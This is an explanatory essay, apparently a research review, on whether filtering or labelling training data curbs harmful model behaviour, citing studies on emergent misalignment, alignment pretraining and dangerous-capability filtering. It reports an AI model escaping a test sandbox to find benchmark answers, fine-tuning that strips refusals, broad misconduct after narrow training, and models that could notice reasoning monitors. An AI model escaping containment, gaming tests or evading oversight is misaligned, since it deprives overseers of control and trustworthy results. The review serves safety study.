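- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee ranked all 25,000 examples by several methods to find those responsible for each behaviour. In the simplest, a Gemini model read and scored each example. Another used a probe trained to detect the behaviour in the model's activations. A third identified examples that had shifted the activations in the same direction as the behaviour. The most elaborate, EK-FAC, uses gradients to estimate how much each example influenced the model's answers. They removed the top 10% of examples, retrained the adapter and compared the result with removing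 the same number at random, then repeated this with 25%.

Targeted removal generally worked no better than random removal for any behaviour except refusal. Removing the 2,500 examples ranked most responsible for the model telling people that their feelings were valid did not make it say so less often. Only about 50 of the 25,000 training examples contained the word "valid" together with a word like "feelings". Rosser and Lee also removed the bold type from every training example, but the model used bold in as many answers as before.

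Most of the habits appeared even without relevant examples. A model trained only on coding problems still leaned liberal and gave both sides of a question. It used less bold type, validated feelings less, and refused no more often than before training. When Rosser and Lee trained on the coding problems plus the examples ranked highest for refusal, the refusals came back.

Filtering reliably removed only the habit of refusing, which developers usually want to keep. If an airline pruned its fine-tuning data to make an assistant less stiff, the assistant might refuse less often but remain stiff.

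### A test in which filtering worked

The ranking methods themselves had some use. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the whole mixture gave harmful or extreme answers to 18.7% of a set of open questions, most of which were unrelated to finance. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from the mixture.

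| Method of removal | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 0 | 0.00% |

The number of harmful examples left doesn't fully explain the results. The activation method left more of them than EK-FAC did, yet the resulting model misbehaved half as often. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that some bad examples matter more than others. They could make the resulting misconduct substantially weaker or stronger by changing which examples they filtered out.

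Filtering worked here because the bad conduct came from one identifiable source. If an airline's assistant became reckless after training on one contractor's transcripts, the airline could probably fix it by removing those transcripts. The airline would have more trouble fixing bad conduct that it couldn't trace to one source.

### Why the other habits survived

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Every example may teach the habit slightly, in which case removing a small set would not eliminate it. Or the model may have learned the habit before fine-tuning, as part of a general idea of how assistants talk, in which case any training that makes it act like an assistant would bring out the habit along with the rest.

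They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, whose mid-training data already included assistant conversations. Starting the mid-trained model's reply with "Okay" made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some habits this eliminated the difference. When they repeated part of the experiment on a version that had not gone through mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, which would make sense if mid-training had taught some of the habits.

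The experiment has clear limits. The adapter was small, and the fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. Most of the seven behaviours are mannerisms, and none is cruelty or deceit. Rosser and Lee filtered only fine-tuning data. If the assistant's habits come from earlier training stages, a developer would have to change the data used in those stages.

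### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared filtering with several other ways of handling bad text in pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each, and tried to prevent offensive language, leaks of personal information, and code that breaks Python's style guide.

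The most successful method, conditional training, keeps the bad text but labels it. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code, and the developer puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, each after its own marker:

P(text | good) and P(text | bad).

When the model is in use, the developer starts the model's output with the "good" marker. The model has learned from all the text, including the vocabulary and facts in the bad part, but it writes as if continuing text from the good part.

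Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score by about 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well and beat conditional training on code style, but on code style and personal information it reduced general ability more than any other method. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would bring out bad text. After ten rounds, conditional training still gave scores up to ten times lower than ordinary pretraining for offensive language and personal information. But the scores kept rising with each round, so an attacker who ran more rounds would have got further.

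This result bears on the Waluigi effect, although Korbak and colleagues were not testing it. Conditional training teaches a model both good and bad writing, under markers that differ by one word. If learning this contrast made bad writing easier to elicit, these models should have been easier to attack than ordinary ones, but they were harder. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the attacker did not control the marker. A user who could insert the "bad" marker would presumably get bad text at once. The airline could strip the marker from passengers' messages, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot stop anyone from using it.

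### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on the same amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%.

As expected, models trained on a larger share of 4chan data wrote more toxic text, up to a share of 20%. Li and colleagues then tried to suppress the toxicity, partly by steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

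| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Every treatment left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one, though with supervised fine-tuning the difference was small. The strong steering that produced the 2.6 also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The fairest comparison may be between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text.

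Li and colleagues explain this by how neatly a model represents toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for complaints have a product of 0.8. Pushing the activations 5 units away from toxicity then also pushes them 4 units away from complaints, so an airline's assistant would lose some of its grasp of what passengers are complaining about. If the product is 0.1, the side effect is only half a unit. In a toy network, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. The evidence from the 1-billion-parameter models is less direct. Probes could detect toxicity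 slightly more accurately in the model trained with 4chan posts.

The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and shrank when the models saw more. Attackers who used the model's weights to search for adversarial prompts still succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the steered clean model, compared with about 80% against either model without steering. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can also leave the steering off, and without it the model is more toxic than the clean one.

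### Text about misbehaving AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied bad conduct other than toxic language, namely deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. People writing online often attribute this conduct to AI systems, and the researchers suspected that a model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate those descriptions.

Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a list of terms to remove nearly all discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile robots and similar beings. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. Each test question described a situation and offered one good and one bad action. They generated documents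 to match the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from a textbook.

The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the result after ordinary fine-tuning, with an instruction in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
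| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Discussion removed, well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. With those examples included, removing the other discussion of AI made little difference. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better after fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, which resembles the 4chan result. This depended on when the stories were added. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last tenth of pretraining, the model still chose the bad action 42% of the time after fine-tuning.

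A model that guesses would choose the bad action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% may mostly reflect uncertainty and is not strong evidence of a bad disposition. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, probably because it had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave, since filtering removes bad examples without adding good ones.

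The good documents also resembled the test. There were about 2,800 for each article question and none for the textbook questions, though the textbook questions covered similar dangers. Stories about kind AI companions, which were less like the test, worked less well. Adding good documents throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%, while filtering lowered it to 48%. An airline following this approach would write detailed accounts of clerks handling difficult passengers patiently, and would spend less effort searching for accounts of rude clerks.

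### Whether a model must know harm to recognise it

These results support the objection that a model kept ignorant of abuse and deceit cannot recognise them. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from pretraining made a model less likely to write such text but worse at identifying it. Li and colleagues found that their models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts rose. Many of the good documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, and a model trained without any such text has little basis for seeing why the tempting choice is wrong.

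A passenger might write, "Thank you so much for leaving my mother's wheelchair in Lisbon." A model trained only on courteous text might take the thanks literally and reply that it was a pleasure.

Supporters of restriction can answer that many deployments don't need this kind of recognition. A model that turns baggage descriptions into codes can work without any knowledge of sarcasm. Where recognition does matter, the airline could leave it to a separate program that reads the incoming messages, although the system as a whole would still contain the knowledge.

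It may sometimes be better to keep a model ignorant. For example, a developer might reasonably leave out text about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has read it could work out when someone is watching. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment suggested that, for technical subjects, a model may also learn to decline whatever looks unfamiliar. This is much less promising for conduct, because rude or dishonest messages usually consist of familiar words.

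The reply is convincing for narrow jobs but weaker for a rebooking conversation, where the model writing the answer needs information about how angry the passenger is and why. The evidence for the objection also comes mainly from toxic language, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for other kinds of conduct, such as dishonesty.

### Narrow training that produces broad misconduct

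Emergent misalignment is the clearest sign that bad conduct remains accessible in an aligned model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model was apparently learning what sort of character would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

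Other data has the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. If an airline fine-tuned its assistant on transcripts of salespeople pushing worthless travel insurance, the assistant might become pushy and also misaligned in other ways.

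Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of the misalignment. They trained four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active. Many of these concerned manipulation, mockery or requests for an "evil" assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than the harmful training had. Weakening features in the misaligned models reduced the rate to about 1% in the best cases. Similarly, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a few directions that existed before fine-tuning lowered the rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

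These experiments suggest that fine-tuning activates a character the model already has. A developer might then try to remove that character from the pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found fictional villains, stories of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from them produced misalignment at rates of up to about 10%. They suggest that training on such pairs may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. They did not test whether removing the pages before pretraining would prevent the character from forming.

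Tice and colleagues came closer to running that test. They fine-tuned their four main models on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, and all four became misaligned, including the one trained without discussion of AI and the one trained on examples of well-behaved AI. Neither removing bad examples nor adding good ones gave reliable protection. But their filter covered AI and other non-human minds, and left in most of the text about human villains.

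Another remedy changes what the model associates with a narrow fault. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. The misalignment disappeared, without the models having to forget how to cheat, when the researchers also trained them on documents that broke the link between such cheating and being bad in general.

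Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, and found that stopping training early usually prevented it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. But Vetter et al. and Tice et al. produced the effect in every model they tried, all with 27 billion parameters or fewer. Differences in data and in the definition of "consistent" probably explain some of the disagreement.

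### Whether the new conduct is the opposite of the old

Emergent misalignment supports only part of the Waluigi argument, which predicts this kind of reversal. It shows that a well-behaved model can turn bad after a little training, but not that the earlier training in good behaviour made this easier. If the earlier training had made it easier, Tice and colleagues' model with the most good examples should have been the easiest to corrupt, and no such pattern appeared.

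The misconduct also varies in kind, so it isn't simply the opposite of the assistant's usual behaviour. In one Gemma model, three features each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same question: fantasies of being worshipped, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same overall rate of misconduct may misbehave in entirely different ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, so that its answers become less consistent even within one role.

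A passenger cannot fine-tune the airline's model, so most of this is the airline's own risk. But Vetter and colleagues cite Afonin and colleagues (2026), who produced broad misconduct just by putting narrow examples in the prompt, which a passenger could also do.

### Aligned models as villains

If training a model to be honest made it easy to elicit a skilled liar, such models ought to be good at playing one. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, which appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in 2026, found that they are rather poor at it. They asked 18 model set-ups to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model listed every way in which a performance departed from the character and rated each from 1 to 5 for severity. The score was

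S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the worst of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times, with lapses of severity 4 and 2, scores 3.1.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. By the formula, the difference between paragons and villains equals about one more point of severity per character. The models tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with threats of violence, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and half-truths.

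Yi and colleagues blame safety training, noting that Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th as a villain although it ranked near the top for general conversation. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They did not compare any model with its version from before safety training. The two set-ups that did worse than Claude Opus 4.1 were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, and Yi and colleagues don't single out either for strict safety training. The penalties also don't always follow the morality of a trait, since heroes described as loyal lost more points on average than villains described as cruel. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Sadiri Javadi and colleagues (2026) in which naming a famous villain was enough to produce villainous conduct that fitted the character.

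The role-play results are compatible with emergent misalignment, because the role-play results concern what a model does when a user asks, while emergent misalignment concerns what it does after someone has changed its weights or found the right feature. In both cases, the bad conduct is mostly crude. Models threaten, boast and praise tyrants, whereas the Waluigi argument describes a character that patiently pretends to be good.

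Crude misconduct is still enough to cause the airline trouble, since neither an insult nor a lie about a refund needs any subtlety.

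## What developers report from released models

Most experiments on restricting a model use small networks. AI companies report on much larger models that people use, which are closer to the model an airline would buy. But these reports are much less informative, because a company chooses what to test and publish, and sometimes the only public explanation is a short post by an employee. None of the companies discussed here reports trying a whitelist. Those that filtered their data picked a dangerous subject and removed some of the text about it.

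### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's doubts

Anthropic filtered some text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data for Claude Opus 4. It wanted to keep the model below ASL-3, a threshold in its safety policy above which a model needs stronger protections. According to a participant in a 2026 online discussion, the model was not conclusively below the threshold. Anthropic then considered filtering for more capable models and decided it would have to remove too much biology and chemistry.

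Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained the company's reasoning. He agreed that a model unable to help with weapons would be attractive, since nobody would have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities in those subjects changed relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the broader filtering, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth that loss.

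This surprised some readers, because Chen and colleagues had written quite favourably about filtering at the same company in 2025. The two accounts may differ more in tone than in substance. With Chen and colleagues' filter, a small model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing on hazardous questions, which could fairly be called a small effect.

Anthropic instead relies mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Part of Wei's argument for them is that a company can update a classifier when someone finds a new jailbreak, whereas changing a pretraining filter means training the model again. He did not rule out filtering out material on subjects with little legitimate use, or papers on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developers.

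### O'Brien's questions

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. Wei had not said whether Anthropic ran these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also had not described the filter, which could have been anything from a list of banned words to a multi-stage procedure. O'Brien also asked whether the tests used textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and how much harmless knowledge the models lost along with the dangerous kind.

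He was particularly interested in what Anthropic had used to replace the removed documents. In his own project, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. If Anthropic had replaced them with unrelated web pages, or with nothing, it might have overestimated how much damage filtering has to cause.

Another commenter pointed out that some of Wei's main claims were predictions. Wei expected that filtering would work less well as models did more of their own research, and that a better filter would remove too much science. Anthropic could test the second prediction fairly cheaply on small models. Someone in the discussion estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000.

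O'Brien's results don't resolve Wei's worry about scientists either. His filtered models kept their scores on MMLU's biology questions, which he takes as a sign that a model can understand biology at a college level without the dangerous part. But a virologist who uses Claude for research needs much more than college biology, and a model could lose most of its research-level virology without its MMLU score dropping.

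O'Brien proposes making two models. The developer pretrains a model on filtered text and then copies it. The developer fine-tunes one copy as usual, and this copy serves more than 99% of users. It might be useful for work up to about the level of a first-year doctoral student, which O'Brien considers enough for nearly everyone. The developer trains the other copy further on the text that the filter removed and any other sensitive material, and offers it only to pre-registered users, such as biologists.

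A filtered model can learn the missing subject if someone supplies enough text. This is otherwise a weakness of filtering, but this plan makes use of it, because a company that keeps the weights private controls who supplies the text. GRAM, a removable-module method that Anthropic helped develop, is meant to produce both versions from a single training run. Either way, the developer still has to decide which biologists to trust, and the plan fails if the version for everyone else contains enough knowledge to be dangerous.

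### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI filtered biosecurity text out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. Because anyone could retrain the model, the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes two kinds of deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

To remove refusals, OpenAI continued the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, but rewarded only helpfulness. The model stopped refusing and kept its abilities.

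The second tried to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous subject. OpenAI collected training data on the subject and trained the model to use tools such as a web browser and a computer terminal. During testing, OpenAI also let the model answer several times and took the most common or best answer. This is a much more demanding test of a filter than a closed-book exam, because the attacker can train the missing knowledge back into the weights and let the model look it up. O'Brien and colleagues had found that none of their safeguards survived a similar combination of fine-tuning and supplied documents.

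Overall, the attacked gpt-oss models scored below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on the company's internal evaluations. OpenAI also compared them with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team. These comparisons help to show how much danger the release added, but they can't separate the filter's effect from the other differences between gpt-oss and o3. The low scores might reflect missing biology knowledge or just a weaker model.

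O'Brien has had trouble reconciling what he calls OpenAI's negative results on filtering with the positive results from his own team and from Chen and colleagues. He wants more public research on how the effect of filtering changes with model size.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a more direct comparison in October 2026. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Before publishing the weights, the company tried to reduce the model's ability to attack software.

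*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how models acquired the ability to find and exploit security flaws. Moonshot had noticed that its models got steadily better at this with more training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general text and code used in mid-training, and to security tasks among those used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

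It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Node.js and the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To succeed, it had to get the program to run code of the attacker's choosing, and it had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores from Moonshot's test:

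| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot's filtered K3 failed 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. An attacker with ten targets would still break into about eight of them, instead of nine. The extra training added 47.7 percentage points to K3's score with the filter and would have added 57.2 without it, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement.

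Allowing three attempts may hide part of the filter's effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% would imply a 54% success rate per attempt, and a score of 81% would imply 42%. The filtered model would then need about 28% more attempts per success, which an attacker could get by running it a little longer. This is only a rough estimate, because real tasks vary in difficulty.

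There are good reasons to expect a weak effect here. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so cuts in later training could not remove what K3 had already learned about security. Exploiting a flaw is also closer to what Casper called a skill than to a set of facts. The test supplies the source code, and the model has to understand it, form a theory about what will break it, and debug the attempt, much as a good programmer does with an ordinary bug. Moonshot kept the programming tasks because it was selling a programming model. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

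Moonshot's stated aim for its new Kimi model was only to avoid publishing weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that Moonshot expected the model to remain behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argued that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years.

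### After the weights came out

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the model's weights were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, by 5 November. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on three cyber ranges, simulated corporate networks that a model tries to break into. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

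K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the institute's tasks, so the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

Kimi K3 had been a much smaller concern in July, when the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent leading models. A few months of further training closed most of that gap, even though Moonshot deliberately left out security data. The tests were different, so they don't show exactly how much the model improved, but Moonshot's own figures also show an improvement.

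In a narrow sense, Moonshot did what it said it would. Mythos 5 was about four months old when K3.1 Pro was released, and Anthropic has more capable models. In July the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at offensive cyber tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor requests and block dangerous ones. Moonshot's release gave a similar ability to people Anthropic would have turned away.

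When developers judge a release by what it adds to the models already available, every release can look harmless beside the previous one while the abilities that anyone can download keep growing. On Moonshot's own test, the filter moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it, so a fairly weak filter is enough by that standard. The next developer can then use K3.1 Pro as the point of comparison.

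### An open question at Thinking Machines

The American company Thinking Machines had faced the same decision in July 2026 with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' most dangerous abilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Moonshot's stated aim concerned only the frontier, but Thinking Machines also considered whether features such as Inkling's ability to work with images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful ability easier to use.

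Thinking Machines also studies whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence, particularly those that depend on specialised knowledge. A developer might reduce that knowledge by choosing the pretraining data carefully or by changing the model later. The company calls this an active research question.

A month later, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits and listed problems for them to work on. One was to build a classifier that finds hazardous text in a very large collection without discarding much harmless science, and that still works on paraphrased or disguised text. Another was to train safeguards that survive deliberate attacks and ordinary further training by a customer.

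The question on the list most relevant to a restricted model is whether it might combine skills and knowledge it learned separately, such as planning, tool use and some relevant science, into a dangerous behaviour that appeared nowhere in its training. A filter examines documents one at a time, so it could pass every document that contributed to such a behaviour.

### Looking it up or working it out

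The most general objection to making a model ignorant is Wei's prediction that filtering would matter less as models used tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they had learned. Anthropic had also tried to filter for this, but he said the result did not give enough assurance against misuse. He did not explain exactly what the company had filtered.

A commenter on Wei's account put the objection in its strongest form by imagining a perfect filter. It would keep all dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights, so no prompt or fine-tuning could extract any, and it would leave the model's ordinary abilities intact. The model could still search the web, read what it finds and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to look for such information, or monitor it while it works. The commenter argued that if either method is reliable,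 the filter is unnecessary.

Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and found a benchmark's answers online. The model did not need to know the answers because it could work out where to get them.

A commenter on O'Brien's research asked whether a filtered model would refuse to explain bombs but still help someone who asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in every direction in under a second. The filter removes the word "bomb" and the recipes but leaves the physics and chemistry. People invented every existing weapon without first reading about it, so a model that reasons well enough could in principle do the same, even without access to the web. The commenter thought the only way to prevent this would be to remove most of the science or damage the model's reasoning, and that either would ruin the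 model for other purposes.

In Moonshot's exploit test, a model has to produce a working attack from source code and a hint. The filtered model succeeded four times out of five. That makes the claim that language models are bad at inventing things, still common when the commenter wrote in 2025, much less reassuring now.

The main reply is that looking information up or working it out is slower than recalling it, and easier to monitor. A model that has memorised a synthesis can write it out in a single answer, while one that hasn't must run searches, open documents and try out ideas, and each step can fail. If a task depends on ten missing facts and the model finds each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. The searches also leave a record, so a company can notice when a user's model has been looking up nerve agents.

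How much restricting a model's knowledge helps depends on whether anyone is watching and whether the model can check its own work. A wrong fact in a chemical synthesis may stay hidden until someone runs the reaction, so errors accumulate. In hacking, the model learns at once whether the attack worked and can try again. The restriction should therefore protect better against chemical and biological weapons than against hacking. This is consistent with the strong results from filtering biology and the weak result at Moonshot, though the two filters also differed in other ways.

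The reply also weakens the claim that monitoring makes a filter unnecessary. No monitor catches every dangerous request. If a monitor misses one in a hundred, it has more chances to catch that request when the model has to search for an hour than when it can answer from memory. Another participant in the discussion said that Anthropic had set itself a very hard task in trying to make a capable model unhelpful even with tools. The participant added that filtering might do more against a model that tries to sabotage its developer's work or avoid monitoring, because what the model can do without outside help matters more there.

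### O'Brien's second thoughts

By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become more worried about how companies would use his research. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had reported both problems, but he now thought the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" because it concentrated on what filtering could do rather than on how attackers could defeat it.

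O'Brien was most critical of his 2025 argument that an attacker who can find the right papers gains little from a model that reads them. He now thinks he was generalising from the chatbots of that summer. He knows how to program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who already has the right papers may gain a great deal from a model that can read them all and plan the work.

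This is a serious correction to the case for keeping models ignorant, which assumes that a model contributes to a crime mainly by providing information. If it contributes mainly labour, a model with no knowledge of a virus can still be very useful to someone who supplies the literature. O'Brien therefore wants methods that stop an open-weight model both from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when the text is in the prompt. He thinks this requires new science and that scaling up known techniques won't achieve it. Aggressive filtering may work for a while, he thinks, but not as models improve.

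He still regards filtering as the simplest available measure and complains that open-weight developers have barely begun to invest in it. One reader, who had seen little sign of filtering from those developers, asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Moonshot is the obvious candidate. Its announcement gave both exploit scores, but the headlines were about a company cutting its model's hacking skills, and anyone who saw only the headlines could easily have overestimated the cut.

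### Who can still intervene

A company that keeps its weights private has other protections if a filter fails. It can screen requests and replies, limit which tools the model may use, close a customer's account, and change any of these within a day. It can therefore use a narrower filter, which removes less of the science. Anthropic's decision to rely on classifiers makes sense in that position, although filtering would still help if someone stole the weights.

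Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses all of this, and nobody can recall the copies. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which makes filtering much more valuable than it is for a closed model. But people who download the weights also have more ways around the filtering. They can retrain the model, connect it to any tool they like, and load a library of papers onto the same computer so that no search engine records what the model reads.

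The reply about monitoring therefore applies almost entirely to closed models. With an open model, the attacker may be the only person able to monitor its use. Filtering still means that an attacker needs some time and skill, which may be enough to stop a careless one.

An airline is in a better position than either kind of developer because it decides what its assistant can access. It can connect the model to the booking system and nothing else, so the model has no way to search for chemistry. A passenger can still paste in a document, but a limit on message length makes this harder. Both measures work the same way whether the airline rents a closed model or runs an open one on its own servers, and neither requires new training.

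An airline that ran K3.1 Pro would have a further reason to limit the assistant's access. Even after Moonshot's filtering, the model could break into most of the software it was tested on, and the airline would be running it near its passenger records and letting strangers instruct it. The assistant should be able to request a change to one passenger's booking through a fixed form, and an ordinary program should check each request. The assistant should have no terminal and no direct connection to the database.

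The developers' filters cover weapons and hacking, so they don't prevent insults or false refund advice. However, Constantin reports that the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. The test measures mistakes, not lies, but a passenger wrongly told that a ticket is non-refundable loses the money in either case. Moonshot achieved this improvement while training the model more heavily in hundreds of subjects, which is the opposite of what a whitelist would do.

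At a hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers need to train models on everything. She suggested that if the public sector used models for very specific tasks, it would be much easier to contain what they do. No developer covered here has reported building a conversational model with a whitelist, so her suggestion remains untested at the scale of the models that public bodies would buy.
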